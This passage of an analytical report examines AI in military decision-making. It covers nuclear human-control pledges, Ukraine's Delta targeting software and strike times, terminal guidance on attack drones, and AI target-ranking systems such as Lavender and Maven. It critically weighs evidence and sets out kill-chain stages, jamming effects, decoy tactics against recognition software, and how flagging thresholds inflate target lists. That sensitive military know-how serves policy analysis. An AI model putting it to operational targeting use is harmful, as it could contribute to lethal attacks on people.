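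The theory is plausible, but the examples could have other explanations. Horowitz himself suggests that dictators may automate because they distrust their soldiers, which could also explain North Korea and Russia. The United States adopted quick-launch plans despite having submarines at sea, so confidence in being able to retaliate doesn't always remove the wish for speed, even if people still make the decision.

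He calls the evidence "nascent" at best and thinks it is hard to make even a weak empirical claim about AI's effect on nuclear stability. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, raise another possible motive for automation, that AI could make nuclear threats more effective. A state might then automate to strengthen its threats, regardless of how much time it had to decide.

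AI could also create a deadline by making weapons easier to find. If drones and sensors could continuously track a country's mobile launchers or submarines, that country might feel pressure to use its nuclear weapons early. Horowitz doubts this will happen soon, because a launcher can move before a strike arrives and tracking submarines would take an enormous number of sensors.

### Promises of human control

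In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the United States promised to keep a "human in the loop" for all actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Britain, France and the United States jointly committed to human control that year. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people, not AI, should control nuclear weapons. Horowitz's list of states that have made such statements does not include Russia.

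These are political statements without a way to check them. In November 2026, the Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* still described human control as a broad principle that needed to be turned into operational safeguards. Two months earlier, NTI's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* warned that states were already integrating AI without adequate guardrails.

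A promise that a person will give the launch order also doesn't cover the information that person relies on. In June 1980, people controlled every weapon, but a faulty chip caused some of them to see false warnings. The American wording is stronger here than the agreement with Xi because it covers the actions that inform the president.

### Could AI give leaders more time?

Horowitz thinks faster recognition of a launch could "buy back time" for a leader to think. Earlier detection could gain little time against missiles from Russia, because satellites already detect them soon after launch. Checking alarms faster could help more. If software had resolved the 1979 alarm in two minutes instead of six to eight, it would have saved four to six minutes, a large gain for a president with ten minutes to decide.

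*Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes software that Northrop Grumman was developing in 2024 to remove false missile tracks using an object's speed, shape and altitude. Other programs could compare a suspected launch with the infrared signatures of earlier launches, or recognise a faulty sensor. In September 2026, the Pentagon announced plans for technology that would combine satellite, radar and other intelligence.

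Nobody has data from a real nuclear attack, so developers must train such software partly on simulations. The 1983 false alarm came from an unusual alignment of the sun, a satellite and the American missile fields, which a simulation could easily have left out. Software that removes most false alarms may also make the remaining ones more convincing. Petrov had reason to doubt a system that had been in service for about a year, but an officer might have no reason to doubt one that had been right for twenty years.

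## Detection-to-strike times in Ukraine

Much of the recent evidence that decision cycles are getting shorter comes from Ukraine, where soldiers and officials report that software has cut the time it takes to strike a target from hours or days to minutes. The improvements seem real, but the reported times start and stop at different points, and none shows how long a person spent deciding whether to fire.

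### How Delta works

Delta, Ukraine's main battlefield software, puts drone video, satellite images, intercepted radio messages and soldiers' reports on one digital map. It grew out of the work of Aerorozvidka, a volunteer group that was experimenting with drones in 2014 to help artillery find targets. *Ukraine's Most Potent Weapon* (Méheut and Konovalova, 2026) reports that each sighting at the time had to go through a chain of radio calls, and the target had often gone by the time the guns could fire. The army largely resisted Delta for years. The defence ministry made it mandatory for all units only in August 2025, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *Ukraine's Intermediate-Range Strike Campaign and New Mechanized Attacks* (2026).

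James Andreasen, a US Army helicopter pilot, saw parts of the system during a six-month assignment supporting Ukraine. Andreasen (2026), in *Borrow What Works*, an article for the Modern War Institute at West Point, describes roughly these steps:

1. A reconnaissance drone sends live video to Vezha, the part of Delta where users choose which of many feeds to watch.
2. Avengers, an AI program, searches the video and marks something that looks like a vehicle.
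3. A person checks the image, classifies the object as precisely as the evidence allows, and adds it to the shared map with its location, the time and the name of whoever reported it.
4. Units nearby see the object immediately. An analyst can refine the identification while a drone crew checks whether it has the range and explosives to attack.
5. The commander responsible for the area, who already has the authority to attack, assigns a weapon.
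6. The crew attacks, and the object's record keeps the history for the next unit.

Méheut and Konovalova watched an attempted drone strike from an underground command post. A red frame on a screen marked a Russian soldier sprinting along a line of trees. A duty officer typed in the coordinates, which marked the location on a map that every nearby unit could see, and three attack drones were in the air within minutes. The first drone missed, so the officer sent the location and a video of the attack to drone teams from two other units.

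Delta also helps the army handle a large number of targets. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *The DELTA combat system records more than 6,600 enemy targets hit* counts over 200,000 drone strikes in June 2026, almost twice the January total. That averages one every 13 seconds, but many crews were working at once along the front, so nobody had to decide in 13 seconds. The count is evidence of how many strikes the army can carry out, but not of how long each one takes from detection to strike. It also includes enemy drones shot down, and units have a reason to record as many strikes as they can because they earn rewards for confirmed ones.

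### What the reported times measure

The best-defined time comes from a battalion chief of staff in Ukraine's Khartiia Corps, who spoke to Méheut and Konovalova. In Business Insider, Epstein (2025) compared strikes before and after Delta. The figure for the earlier delay came from Yurii Myronenko, a deputy defence minister. Euromaidan Press' *8th Corps pioneers “Uber” for strikes* (2026) reports the 8th Corps' claims for Target Hub, which assigns the nearest available weapon to each target. UNITED24 Media repeats an estimate that suppliers and users of a satellite service gave the Wall Street Journal. Euromaidan Press' *Data-driven warfare* (2025) gives official figures for the AI program.

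| Case | Before | After | What the time covers | Weapon flight included? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artillery (Méheut and Konovalova) | At least 20 min | 3–5 min | From a unit's report to the first shells fired | No |
| Small attack drones (Méheut and Konovalova) | Not given | "Within minutes" | From logged coordinates to drones in the air | No |
| Delta in general (Epstein) | Up to 72 h | Often within 2 min | Before: from detection to passing on the data. After: spotting, targeting and striking | Before, no; after, apparently |
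| Target Hub (Euromaidan Press) | Three days | "Minutes" | How long Russian troops have to escape | Unclear |
| Satellite images (UNITED24 Media) | Not given | Up to 90% less | Locating and hitting a target | Apparently |
| AI video search (Euromaidan Press) | Not given | 2.2 s | Detecting one piece of equipment | No |

The Khartiia figure is the most useful because the officer compared the same part of the process before and after. It still excludes the search for the target and the shell's flight time, which would add about a minute at a range of 15 km. On the day the article appeared, The New Voice of Ukraine's *Ukraine cuts drone strike loop to 3–5 minutes* reported the figure as the time from detecting a target to hitting it with a drone.

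The drop from 72 hours to two minutes combines two different measurements. Passing on data about a target took up to 72 hours. The two minutes seems to include the strike, although *Ukraine's digital war tool cut the time between finding and striking*, a summary of Epstein's report, describes it as the time needed to pass on the data. The difference matters because a small drone flying at 100 km per hour covers only 3.3 km in two minutes, so a crew usually needs a drone already close to the target to hit it within two minutes of spotting it.

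The 2.2 seconds covers only part of one stage, and people still have to find what the software misses. According to Andreasen, the ministry claims the software identifies 70 percent of the enemy vehicles and equipment visible in the video. Euromaidan Press calls the same number "accuracy", which could instead mean how often the software is right when it marks something, and a program could do well on one measure and badly on the other.

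For long-range weapons, the flight takes up most of the time between detection and strike. CSIS's *Does Ukraine Already Have Functional CJADC2 Technology?* mentions a Ukrainian strike in May 2024 on a refinery about 900 miles to the east. A propeller drone flying at 50 metres per second would take eight hours to get there, but the delay matters little when the target can't move. By May 2026, Ukraine was also hitting trucks more than 100 km behind the front. The Institute for the Study of War reports that Ukrainian crews patrolled the roads with Hornet strike drones, so a weapon was already nearby when a truck appeared.

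### Which stages got shorter

In the US Army's usual process, as Andreasen describes it, a drone crew reports a sighting to an intelligence section, which validates it. A headquarters then decides how important the target is, another cell chooses a weapon, and the order travels back down. Soldiers often retype coordinates or send screenshots because their systems don't connect. A shared map removes most of this relaying and lets people do the remaining jobs at the same time. Target Hub is meant to shorten the search for an available weapon, and a drone already overhead saves the time of launching one and flying it there.

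Removing human approval seems to have played little part in shortening these times. In Andreasen's account, a person confirms what the software has found and a local commander decides to attack. In a case described in another Modern War Institute article, analysts checked a vehicle hidden under trees, then an officer miles away reviewed the target and sent a drone, all within minutes. But the Ukrainian army did move much of the authority to give approval from distant headquarters to the lowest level able to act. Some units also cut out a layer of command. *Time Domain* (Honcharuk, 2026) reports that in Lasar's Group, a National Guard drone unit, intelligence findings directly generate the tasks for distributing ammunition.

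The speed-up formula, *T* / (*T* − *h*), gives a rough limit on how much removing approval could have sped up the process in the Khartiia case. The whole sequence now takes at most five minutes, including any approval. If approval took no longer before the change than it does now, it took at most five of the original 20 minutes. Removing approval alone would then have made the process at most 20 / (20 − 5), or 1.33, times as fast. The actual changes made it four to almost seven times as fast.

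Approval may have taken longer when requests had to go to a distant headquarters, but letting a local commander decide would also avoid that delay. Removing approval could save a larger share of the detection-to-strike time now that the other stages are shorter.

Getting satellite images faster can make little difference when identifying a target is slow. UNITED24 Media reports that the satellite service's images reach front-line units about 15 minutes after they are taken, without the usual layers of review. In NDTV's *How Ukraine's Satellite Intelligence Move Is Saving Money, Time, Lives*, a Ukrainian fighter says that information from human sources, by contrast, needed at least two days of central review. But The Public's *Ukraine is using real-time satellite imagery to speed up drone strikes* describes soldiers who watched a building for three days before concluding that Russian officers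 were using it to plan operations. Eliminating the 15-minute delay would have shortened those three days by about a third of one percent.

### Russia's strikes

*The Evolution of Russia's Precision Strike* (Kaushal and Cranny-Evans, 2026) traces the Russian side. It is a study for the British think tank RUSI, with funding from US European Command's Russia Strategic Initiative. Soviet planners in the 1980s wanted to connect reconnaissance directly to precision weapons so that units could attack targets in real time. Russian units came close to this in 2014 and 2015 at Debaltseve and Donetsk airport in eastern Ukraine, routinely completing their kill chains within minutes.

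Those battles took place in small areas that the Russians could fill with drones and other sensors. The same methods failed on the much larger front of 2022. Some Ukrainian soldiers recalled that nearly three hours passed between detection and shelling, although Russian guns hit one Ukrainian battery while it was still getting into position. Long-range strikes on air defences were slower still, because targeting data went to Moscow and then to a military district, which worked it into a 24-hour plan.

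Russian artillery was deadly even when it was slow. By June 2022 it was killing up to 100 Ukrainian soldiers a day, helped by a huge advantage in shells and by targets that were mostly concentrated. Precision mattered more once the Ukrainians spread out and Western rockets began destroying Russian ammunition stores.

The Russians recovered partly by using the Lancet, a drone that exploded on impact and could fly for only 40 minutes. A reconnaissance drone with four hours' endurance would find a Ukrainian gun and watch it until a Lancet arrived. If the first Lancet missed, the crew could send another. LostArmour, a pro-Russian website, recorded just over 1,800 Lancet strikes in 2024, twice as many as in the previous two years combined.

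Russia also created the Rubicon Centre, an elite drone unit that hunts Ukrainian drone crews, radars and jammers. These attacks can slow Ukraine's kill chain without making Russia's any faster, much as Boyd recommended.

The long-range campaign has become more effective, although planning has not become faster. Kaushal and Cranny-Evans find that four to eight days still typically pass between waves of missile and drone attacks. Each wave now lasts longer and hits the same targets again, which makes repairs harder.

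Better strikes have not given Russia the breakthroughs it wants. Its forces can increasingly suppress Ukrainian defences, but they lack skilled, mobile troops to move through the gaps, and those that get through are often surrounded. The Ukrainians can also hit advancing Russian troops. Russian theorists have proposed using precision strikes to open temporary "tunnels" for fast-moving units, but Kaushal and Cranny-Evans see no sign that the army has agreed on a solution.

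### Does the faster side win?

Kateryna Bondar of CSIS told Méheut and Konovalova, "The faster your kill chain, the more likely you're to win." This claim has some support from an exercise in Germany in which, Andreasen reports, a platoon-sized Ukrainian team stopped an American armoured brigade. But the Ukrainians also had specialised drone crews and years of combat experience, so the exercise can't isolate the effect of speed.

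The front has moved slowly. The Institute for the Study of War puts the Russian advance at 13.2 square kilometres a day in 2025 and 2.9 in the first four months of 2026, excluding areas that small groups had only infiltrated. The campaign to take the city of Pokrovsk lasted 22 months. In May 2026 neither side could break through on a large scale, because drones threatened everything within 15 to 25 kilometres of the front.

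Bondar's claim is about being faster than the opponent, so these figures don't refute it. Both sides have become quicker since 2022, and she thinks Ukraine still has the better software. Ukraine has also done well against Russia's larger army, which lost a net 116 square kilometres in April 2026. But the Institute for the Study of War attributes Ukraine's recent success to several causes, including better planning, attacks on air defences and supply roads, and Russia's loss of access to the Starlink satellite network. It credits Delta mainly with helping commanders plan, and nobody has worked out how much of the success came from saving minutes on each strike.

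Fast strikes may also help defenders more than attackers, because attackers have to leave cover and cross ground under drone surveillance, while defenders can stay hidden for longer. If so, faster strikes by both sides could slow movement at the front.

### Adapting over weeks

Honcharuk, who was Ukraine's prime minister from 2019 to 2020, thinks the decisive speed is how quickly a force changes its equipment and tactics. A unit has to notice a problem in battle, find a solution, build it and train people to use it before the enemy can respond. He distinguishes this from tempo, which is how fast a force acts with the tactics it already has. In his scheme, a unit makes small fixes overnight, improves its next batch of equipment about every six weeks, and develops a new generation about every six months.

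If a unit changes its drones' radio frequency every six weeks and the enemy takes four weeks to learn to jam each new frequency, the drones work well for four weeks out of six. If the enemy takes eight weeks, the drones work well all the time. Approving each strike 30 seconds sooner would not change either result.

The other studies give his argument some independent support. Kaushal and Cranny-Evans describe an operation near Pokrovsk in which Russian drones used a frequency that Ukrainian countermeasures weren't ready for, and several villages fell before the Ukrainians adapted. Rubicon's advantage did not last either. According to the Institute for the Study of War, Ukraine began a campaign to kill the unit's operators no later than August 2025 and had greatly weakened the unit by early 2026.

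Honcharuk has a stake in this argument. He co-founded and chairs UFORCE, a British-Ukrainian defence technology company, and heads Aerorozvidka's supervisory board. He also helped build the Nemesis brigade, which is one of his two main examples; the other is Lasar's Group. He wants governments to fund teams of soldiers, engineers and manufacturers instead of buying particular systems, a change that could benefit companies like his.

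He credits Nemesis with destroying more than $3 billion of Russian equipment and Lasar's Group with $12 billion. But he chose units that had already succeeded and did not compare them with units that adapted quickly and still did badly. He found that every successful unit has its own engineers, but this doesn't show that the engineers made them successful, since good units may attract more money and talent.

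### Moving targets

Even if adaptation matters more over a whole war, a delay of minutes can determine whether a particular strike succeeds. A truck driving at 30 km per hour travels 2 km in four minutes and 10 km in 20 minutes. If nobody is watching it and it can go in any direction, the area where it might be is 25 times as large after the longer delay. Roads make the search easier, but as Andreasen points out, a vehicle may reach cover or leave the weapon's range before the report arrives.

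Speed matters less when a drone keeps the target in view. Russian crews could wait for a Lancet to arrive because another drone was watching the gun they were targeting. How much a slow approval matters depends largely on the weapon. If approval takes an extra 30 seconds, a truck driving at 30 km/h moves another 250 metres. An unguided shell aimed at its old position would miss, but a drone pilot could still follow the truck.

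## Why drones in Ukraine are being given autonomy

A drone pilot can follow a moving truck only while the radio link works. In Ukraine the link often fails in the last few hundred metres before the target, and most of the autonomy on attack drones there is meant to guide them over that distance.

### Flying an attack drone

The usual weapon is the first-person-view (FPV) drone, a small quadcopter that carries up to 1.5 kg of explosive into its target. The pilot wears goggles that show the view from the drone's camera. In *I Fought in Ukraine and Here's Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck*, Jajcay (2025) describes six months as a volunteer in a Ukrainian FPV team. To keep costs down, the team's drones were built without a compass, satellite receiver or other navigation aid, so a second person gave the pilot directions.

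For each correction, the picture travels to the pilot's goggles, the pilot reacts, the command travels back, and the motors respond. Radio waves cover 10 km in about 33 microseconds, so nearly all the delay comes from the pilot and from the equipment that processes and relays the signal. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* mentions signal delays of two to three seconds, in which a truck at 60 km/h moves 33 to 50 metres. Delays that long can't be normal for a direct link, because a pilot watching a three-second-old picture would struggle to avoid a tree. In a 2025 RUSI study, *Emergent Approaches to Combined Arms Manoeuvre in Ukraine*, Watling notes that FPV pilots need extremely low latency.

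### How the link fails

By the radar horizon formula, an antenna 5 metres high can reach a drone flying at 100 metres from about 50 km away over flat ground. If the drone drops to 1 metre, the range falls to 13 km, and hills, buildings and trees can make it much shorter. Jajcay's pilots sat up to 10 km from the target and began to lose the signal as their drones descended. Sometimes a pilot would fly the drone higher, point it at the target and hope that inertia would carry it there.

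Jammers make this worse by flooding the control frequencies with noise. CSIS describes portable Russian jammers that protect valuable equipment out to 200 or 300 metres. A drone flying at 100 km/h takes about nine seconds to cross the last 250 metres, when steering matters most.

Enemy jamming brought down the drone in 31 percent of the sorties flown by Jajcay's team. Ukrainian jamming accounted for about 3 percent, and interference from other drones for at least another 3 percent. The drone hit its intended target in 43 percent of sorties. If the drones lost to enemy jamming had done as well as the rest, the figure would have been about 62 percent.

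### Terminal guidance

Terminal guidance is onboard software that flies the last part of the attack. The details differ between products, but CSIS's account of two Ukrainian systems gives roughly this sequence:

1. The pilot flies the drone to the target area. If jamming disrupts the link on the way, a cruise control can hold its height, speed and direction until it comes out the other side.
2. The pilot finds a target in the video, with the help of an enlarged picture in a corner of the screen.
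3. The pilot flips a switch to lock on, which soldiers call "pixel lock".
4. One algorithm follows the target from frame to frame while another flies the drone. A neural network may also keep redrawing the target's outline as it moves.
5. The drone dives. If the link survives, the pilot can still adjust the aim slightly. If it fails, the attack continues.

The New York Times' *The Dawn of the A.I. Drone* (2025) describes an attack on a warehouse where Ukrainian soldiers believed a Russian drone team was hiding. Jamming had stopped two ordinary drones. A pilot and his navigator then sent a Bumblebee, a drone from a venture led by the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. They checked the building against a map and locked the drone onto it. The drone lost its signal during the dive but still hit the wall. It was unclear whether the strike harmed anyone.

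In this case, people chose the building and decided to attack it. The software took over steering and tracking the target, which meant that nobody could call off the attack once the link had failed.

That last change grows as the software improves. Underdog, a guidance module made by the Ukrainian company NORDA Dynamics, could at first lock on from 400 metres, and by summer 2025 from 2,000. At 100 km/h, this increases the time between the pilot's decision and the impact from 14 seconds to 72, long enough for a bus to pull up beside the target. The pilot therefore has to decide earlier, which is a form of pre-authorisation and the opposite of what one would expect if the purpose were to decide at the last possible moment.

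Software may also take over some target identification. Pavlov and Hunder, in Reuters' *Ukrainian drone pilots look to AI for battlefield edge* (2025), quote a pilot whose system had learned to recognise cars and motorcycles. If he marks a point when the drone is two or three kilometres from a car, the software adjusts the aim to the car. This is harmless when the car is alone on the road, but when several vehicles are close together, the software partly determines which one the drone aims at.

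### Hit rates

Many of the published hit rates come from companies that sell guidance systems. Defence Connect's *The Fourth Law announces successful results* reports a claim by The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian manufacturer. DroneXL (2026) quotes a sales pamphlet for the Bumblebee, and Aviation Week's *Autonomy Software Key To Restoring Precision To Munitions* (2026) interviews the president of the American company Shield AI. RBC-Ukraine repeats Le Monde's report of a trial by a front-line unit. Modern Ghana's *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys* cites a Russian Telegram channel on the Hornet, a longer-range drone also from Schmidt's venture.

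| Report | Origin of the figure | Without guidance | With guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSIS | Researchers' interviews with soldiers and manufacturers | 10–20% | 70–80% |
| Jajcay | One team's own count | 43% | Not given |
| RBC-Ukraine | A unit's trial | Not given | First 10 launches all hit |
| Modern Ghana | Russian analysts of Ukrainian drones | Not given | Over 80% |
| Defence Connect | Manufacturer | Not given | 2–5 times as many successes |
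| DroneXL | Manufacturer | Not given | Over 70% |
| Aviation Week | Manufacturer, for several conflicts | Not given | 75% or more |

The numbers agree surprisingly well, but none comes from a test that sent both kinds of drone against the same targets under the same jamming. Ten hits out of ten are compatible with a true rate as low as 69 percent. The size of the gain is unclear, because CSIS's summary gives an improvement of three to four times while its ranges allow 3.5 to 8 times. The study gives highly skilled pilots a success rate of 30 to 50 percent without guidance, so their gain would be much smaller.

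A weapons officer in a Ukrainian drone regiment, however, told Watling that his pilots would never use pixel lock if they could keep the video feed, because it caused "a massive reduction in effectiveness" against most targets. The exceptions were air defence systems, other drones and jamming antennas, which have fairly regular outlines. Technicians also told The New York Times that AI-enhanced weapons were brittle and less accurate than weapons under skilled human control.

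Both accounts can be right, because the value of the software depends on how often the link fails. Suppose a good pilot hits with 60 percent of the drones whose link holds and with none of the others, while the software hits with 40 percent whatever happens to the link:

| Link holds in | Pilot alone | Software |
|---|---|---|
| 90% of attacks | 54% | 40% |
| 20% of attacks | 12% | 40% |

The same module would lower the hit rate by about a quarter in one place and more than triple it in another. Pilots would do best to use it only when they expect to lose the signal, but they have to lock on to the target before that happens.

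### Lost locks and decoys

Nobody seems to have published a count of how often these systems lose a target or attack the wrong one. A soldier whose unit tested AI targeting told Euromaidan Press that it was "still raw, unfinished tech" and did badly against vehicles driving over uneven ground. The New York Times watched Underdog chase a car successfully for half an hour, but in daylight, with no other traffic and no branches in the way.

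Both armies use inflatable tanks and dummy guns, and CSIS found that these can fool software as well as people. Russian troops have painted vehicles in zebra-like stripes to confuse AI targeting, as a photograph in Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long-range drone strike system* (2026) shows. Developers retrain their software on new footage, so the advantage may shift every few weeks. They claim the software can detect some camouflaged targets that people miss.

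### How many drones have it

In 2024 Ukraine began buying 10,000 drones with AI features, about half a percent of the nearly two million it acquired that year. By the end of 2025 one company, NORDA, had delivered more than 50,000 Underdog modules to front-line units. Euromaidan Press' *Battlefield math is changing in Ukraine* (2025) reports that Ukraine's procurement agency delivered 2.4 million FPV drones in 2025, so NORDA's modules would have equipped about 2 percent of them. Other companies also sold modules, so the true share was higher, but The New York Times still found drones under full human control "far more abundant".

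Use has grown since then. *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (Axe, 2026) reports that terminal guidance spread to fixed-wing drones in 2026 and that these began hitting Russian supply convoys relentlessly in the spring. *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes* (Rozouvan, 2026) cites a defence source who said Ukraine had used more than 10,000 Hornets in three months, mostly with AI guidance. Even if every Hornet had hit, that would be about 3,300 strikes a month, under 2 percent of the 200,000 drone strikes that the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine counted in June. Their effect may be much larger than their share of strikes, since few other drones can reach a moving convoy so far behind the front.

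### Fibre-optic cable

Another way to beat jamming is to replace the radio with a cable. As it flies, the drone unwinds a thin optical fibre that carries the video and commands. Jammers can't disrupt the signal, the crew doesn't have to wait for a free frequency, and the drone can land beside a road and watch for hours until a vehicle passes.

The cable can snag, and the drone can't easily circle or double back. Jajcay found that a drone with 10 km of cable cost about twice as much as a radio-controlled one, and several pilots he met resisted using the cabled ones. Watling adds that the enemy can still find and attack a pilot who uses a cable. Even so, a former chairman of Ukraine's AI committee told Euromaidan Press that Russia's fibre-optic drones had turned out far more effective than AI-based targeting.

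This is good evidence that slow human decisions were not the main reason FPV attacks failed. A cable reconnects the pilot without changing their judgment or reaction time, so it would have helped little if slow decisions had been the main problem.

### Too few pilots, and pilots under attack

According to Jajcay, a basic course for drone pilots took about five weeks, its graduates still needed practice, and real proficiency took months of training. CSIS reports that soldiers can learn to use drones with autonomous features in 30 minutes to a day. The comparison slightly overstates the software's advantage, because with most of these systems someone must still fly the drone to the target area. But an army short of soldiers would want a weapon that is easier to use even if it attacked no faster.

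Ukraine also wants to keep its drone operators alive. Mykhailo Fedorov, then the digital minister, said in RBC-Ukraine's *AI will remove drone operators from battlefield* that he wanted operators to control drones from any city in the country, with autonomy to follow. He was responding to Rubicon's attacks on drone crews. The Bumblebee's makers already advertise that it can be controlled over the internet. This is likely to add delay, which an army concerned mainly with speed would avoid.

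People can still make the decisions in an attack that puts no soldiers on the battlefield. In December 2024, Ukrainian forces attacked near the village of Lyptsi with dozens of ground robots and FPV drones and no infantry. CSIS notes that people steered all the robots and drones by remote control.

### Interceptors, guns and swarms

Speed matters more when a drone has to hit another drone. Suppose an interceptor flying at 80 metres per second attacks a Shahed flying at 50, and the pilot first sees the Shahed clearly at 300 metres. The pilot has 10 seconds to line up if the interceptor approaches from behind, but 2.3 seconds if it approaches head-on. In the head-on case, the two drones close 39 of the 300 metres during a total delay of 0.3 seconds in the video and the pilot's response.

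Software can correct the course much faster. StrategyPage's *Ukrainian Drone AI Terminal Guidance* (2026) reports that Ukraine's P1-Sun Long interceptor has terminal guidance trained on more than 10,000 videos of interceptions. It says the interceptor destroys Shaheds "nearly every time", but gives no count of launches and misses. The steering has to be fast, but a Shahed flies slowly enough that a person can usually decide to attack it well before the final approach. Large raids also strain the defence because each interceptor needs a crew for the length of its flight.

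In gun turrets with automatic target recognition, a person similarly approves firing while the machine aims, which requires continuous corrections. An FPV drone at 100 km/h covers its last 300 metres in 11 seconds. That is barely enough time for someone to approve firing at one drone, and too little for several arriving together. Firing automatically at anything that approaches would be risky, though, because the drone might be friendly. Jajcay recalls Ukrainian infantry switching on their jammers whenever they heard a drone, without waiting to find out whose it was.

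The Fourth Law plans to go further, with sentry drones that would launch themselves at FPV drones attacking a trench. In that situation a person really would have too few seconds to respond, but when CSIS described the company's plan, the sentry drones were still its last stage.

The main problem with swarms, in which drones coordinate with one another, is that one pilot may have to confirm many targets at once. CSIS found only small experiments with swarms in early 2025. Later that year The New York Times described an app that could pass drones between pilots or organise them into closely timed attacks, which is a step towards a swarm but leaves people in charge.

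### Drones that choose their own targets

Ukraine says a person must make any decision to strike. In June 2025, the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* reported that drones still generally needed an operator for tasks such as identifying a target. But The New York Times reported that some drones could identify targets by themselves at the end of a flight, and that a company called X-Drone had trained software to search for a stationary object, such as an oil tank, and hit it without a pilot. The Times knew of no drone that automated every step of a mission.

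Janes describes the Hornet's system as capable of detecting, tracking and engaging targets autonomously. But crews may not use that ability, and the report of 10,000 Hornets doesn't specify how often a person chose the target.

The most specific case is a Russian Molniya drone that hit a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia on July 6, 2026, killing three people. LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток вже неможливо* (2026) reports that analysis of the wreckage showed the drone had selected its own target using AI. Wreckage can show what software a drone carried, but it is weaker evidence of what an operator did before or during the flight. If the report is right, someone gave up control over whom the drone would kill, and lack of time can't be the reason, because a petrol station doesn't move.

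### How much of this is about speed

Long-range drones have the least need for quick decisions. An operator of the Lyutyi, which Ukraine uses against Russian oil refineries, told CSIS that he receives a plan of 15 to 20 pages describing the mission minute by minute. Some long-range drones use autonomy to replace the signal they lose when crossing a belt of jamming 60 km wide. They compare camera images with stored maps.

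| Use of autonomy | Main reason | State of use |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal guidance on FPV drones | Lost link, then scarce pilots | Growing, but a small share in 2025 |
| Terminal guidance on Hornets | Lost link | Thousands a month in 2026 |
| Navigation of long-range drones | Lost link | In regular use |
| Steering interceptors in the final approach | Latency | In use |
| Aiming gun turrets at drones | Latency, or throughput in a mass attack | In use, numbers unclear |
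| Swarms | Throughput and scarce pilots | Mostly experiments |
| Sentry drones that launch themselves | Latency | Planned |
| Searching for targets without a pilot | Lost link or scarce pilots | A few reported cases |

Very little of the autonomy now in use was added because people take too long to decide whether to attack. Where latency is the main reason for autonomy, the software mostly steers and aims after a person has decided to attack.

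Terminal guidance can still make a kill chain much faster, because fewer drones miss. Jajcay's team needed about 15 minutes from a request to a strike in good conditions. At that pace, a crew that sends one drone at a time and hits with 15 percent of them would need 100 minutes per hit on average. With a 75 percent hit rate, it would need 20 minutes, even if the pilot took just as long to choose each target.

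## AI-assisted targeting in Gaza and Iran

Most autonomous functions on drones in Ukraine take over after a person has chosen a target. In Gaza and Iran, Israel and the United States used software earlier, to find and rank possible targets for officers to approve. Such software, called a decision-support system, influences what an army attacks and how many targets it can attack in a day, but it doesn't fire weapons.

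### From raw data to an approved target

The best-known American system is the Maven Smart System, made by the company Palantir. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, describes what it does, and Airwars' *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain* covers similar systems that look for people. Put together, the steps are roughly these:

1. The software collects radar signals, satellite and drone images, intercepted messages and other reports, and combines them into one picture of the battlefield.
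2. It searches for candidates. One program may pick out a launcher in an image, while another scores people on how closely their calls, contacts and movements resemble those of known fighters.
3. It sorts the candidates by type and ranks them by importance.
4. It suggests which unit should attack, by what route and with which weapon.
5. An officer reviews the candidate and approves or rejects the strike.
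6. After the strike, the software goes through the damage reports and produces a new list.

Airwars, a London group that tracks civilian harm, illustrates the process with a fictional strike. A phone enters a disused community centre that an army is watching. Software translates a text message as "launching soon", matches the phone to a 30-year-old man, and gives him a risk score of seven out of ten, just enough to classify him as an enemy fighter. The analyst doesn't speak the dialect, the translator is unavailable, and the army allows three minutes to review the evidence. The analyst skips some of it and confirms the score. Airwars wrote the story as a warning, and it can't show how often this happens, but it illustrates why a quick review may achieve little. The analyst would have had to check the original message to find a translation error.

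The share of wrong names on a list also depends on how rare fighters are. Suppose a program scores 100,000 men, of whom 10,000 are fighters, and flags 90 percent of the fighters and 5 percent of everyone else. The list then contains 9,000 fighters and 4,500 civilians, so a third of the names are wrong. If the army wants more targets, it can lower the score required for flagging. The program might then flag 95 percent of the fighters and 15 percent of the others. This would add 9,500 names, of which only 500 are fighters.

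### Gospel and Lavender

Israel has used two such systems in Gaza. Gospel mainly recommends buildings and other structures as targets, while Lavender flags people it links to Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of the Israeli military, told the news site Ynet in 2023 that his forces used to produce about 50 targets a year in Gaza. He said a new "machine" produced 100 a day during the 2021 war. That is 730 times the old rate, although analysts would presumably have worked faster in wartime even without the software.

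The best-known account of Lavender is an April 2024 investigation by the journalist Yuval Abraham for +972 Magazine and Local Call. He interviewed six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers who had worked with AI targeting during the war. They said Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants in the first weeks. After staff checked a sample of several hundred names and judged about 90 percent of them correct, the army allowed officers to adopt the list without examining the evidence behind each name. The "20 seconds" per target that Hill and Gerras cite comes from one of these officers, who recalled doing dozens of such reviews a day, mainly to check that the target was a man.

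The Israeli military denied using AI to identify terrorists or predict whether someone is a terrorist. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said analysts must independently verify that each target meets the legal definitions and the army's own restrictions.

This reply contradicts the officers on what the software does, but less directly on how people used it, because officers can neglect a check that the rules require. Six officers with first-hand knowledge are enough to take the account seriously, but 20 seconds is an estimate from memory and can't establish the average across the army. Review logs might settle the matter, but neither side has published any.

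If the officers are right, the reviews were short mostly because of how few people the army assigned to them. Spending 20 seconds on each of 37,000 names takes about 206 hours, roughly a week's work for five people. Spending ten minutes on each would take about 6,200 hours, which a hundred officers could finish in eight days. Qualified officers may have been scarce, but that would still be a staffing problem rather than a lack of time to decide.

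Some of these strikes did have a short deadline. According to Abraham, another program alerted officers when a suspect entered his family home, and the army often attacked there. The suspect might leave within the hour, but officers could have examined whether he was a fighter days earlier. They had to wait until the last moment only to establish who else was in the house, and checking the target's sex does not establish that.

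### Maven and the campaign against Iran

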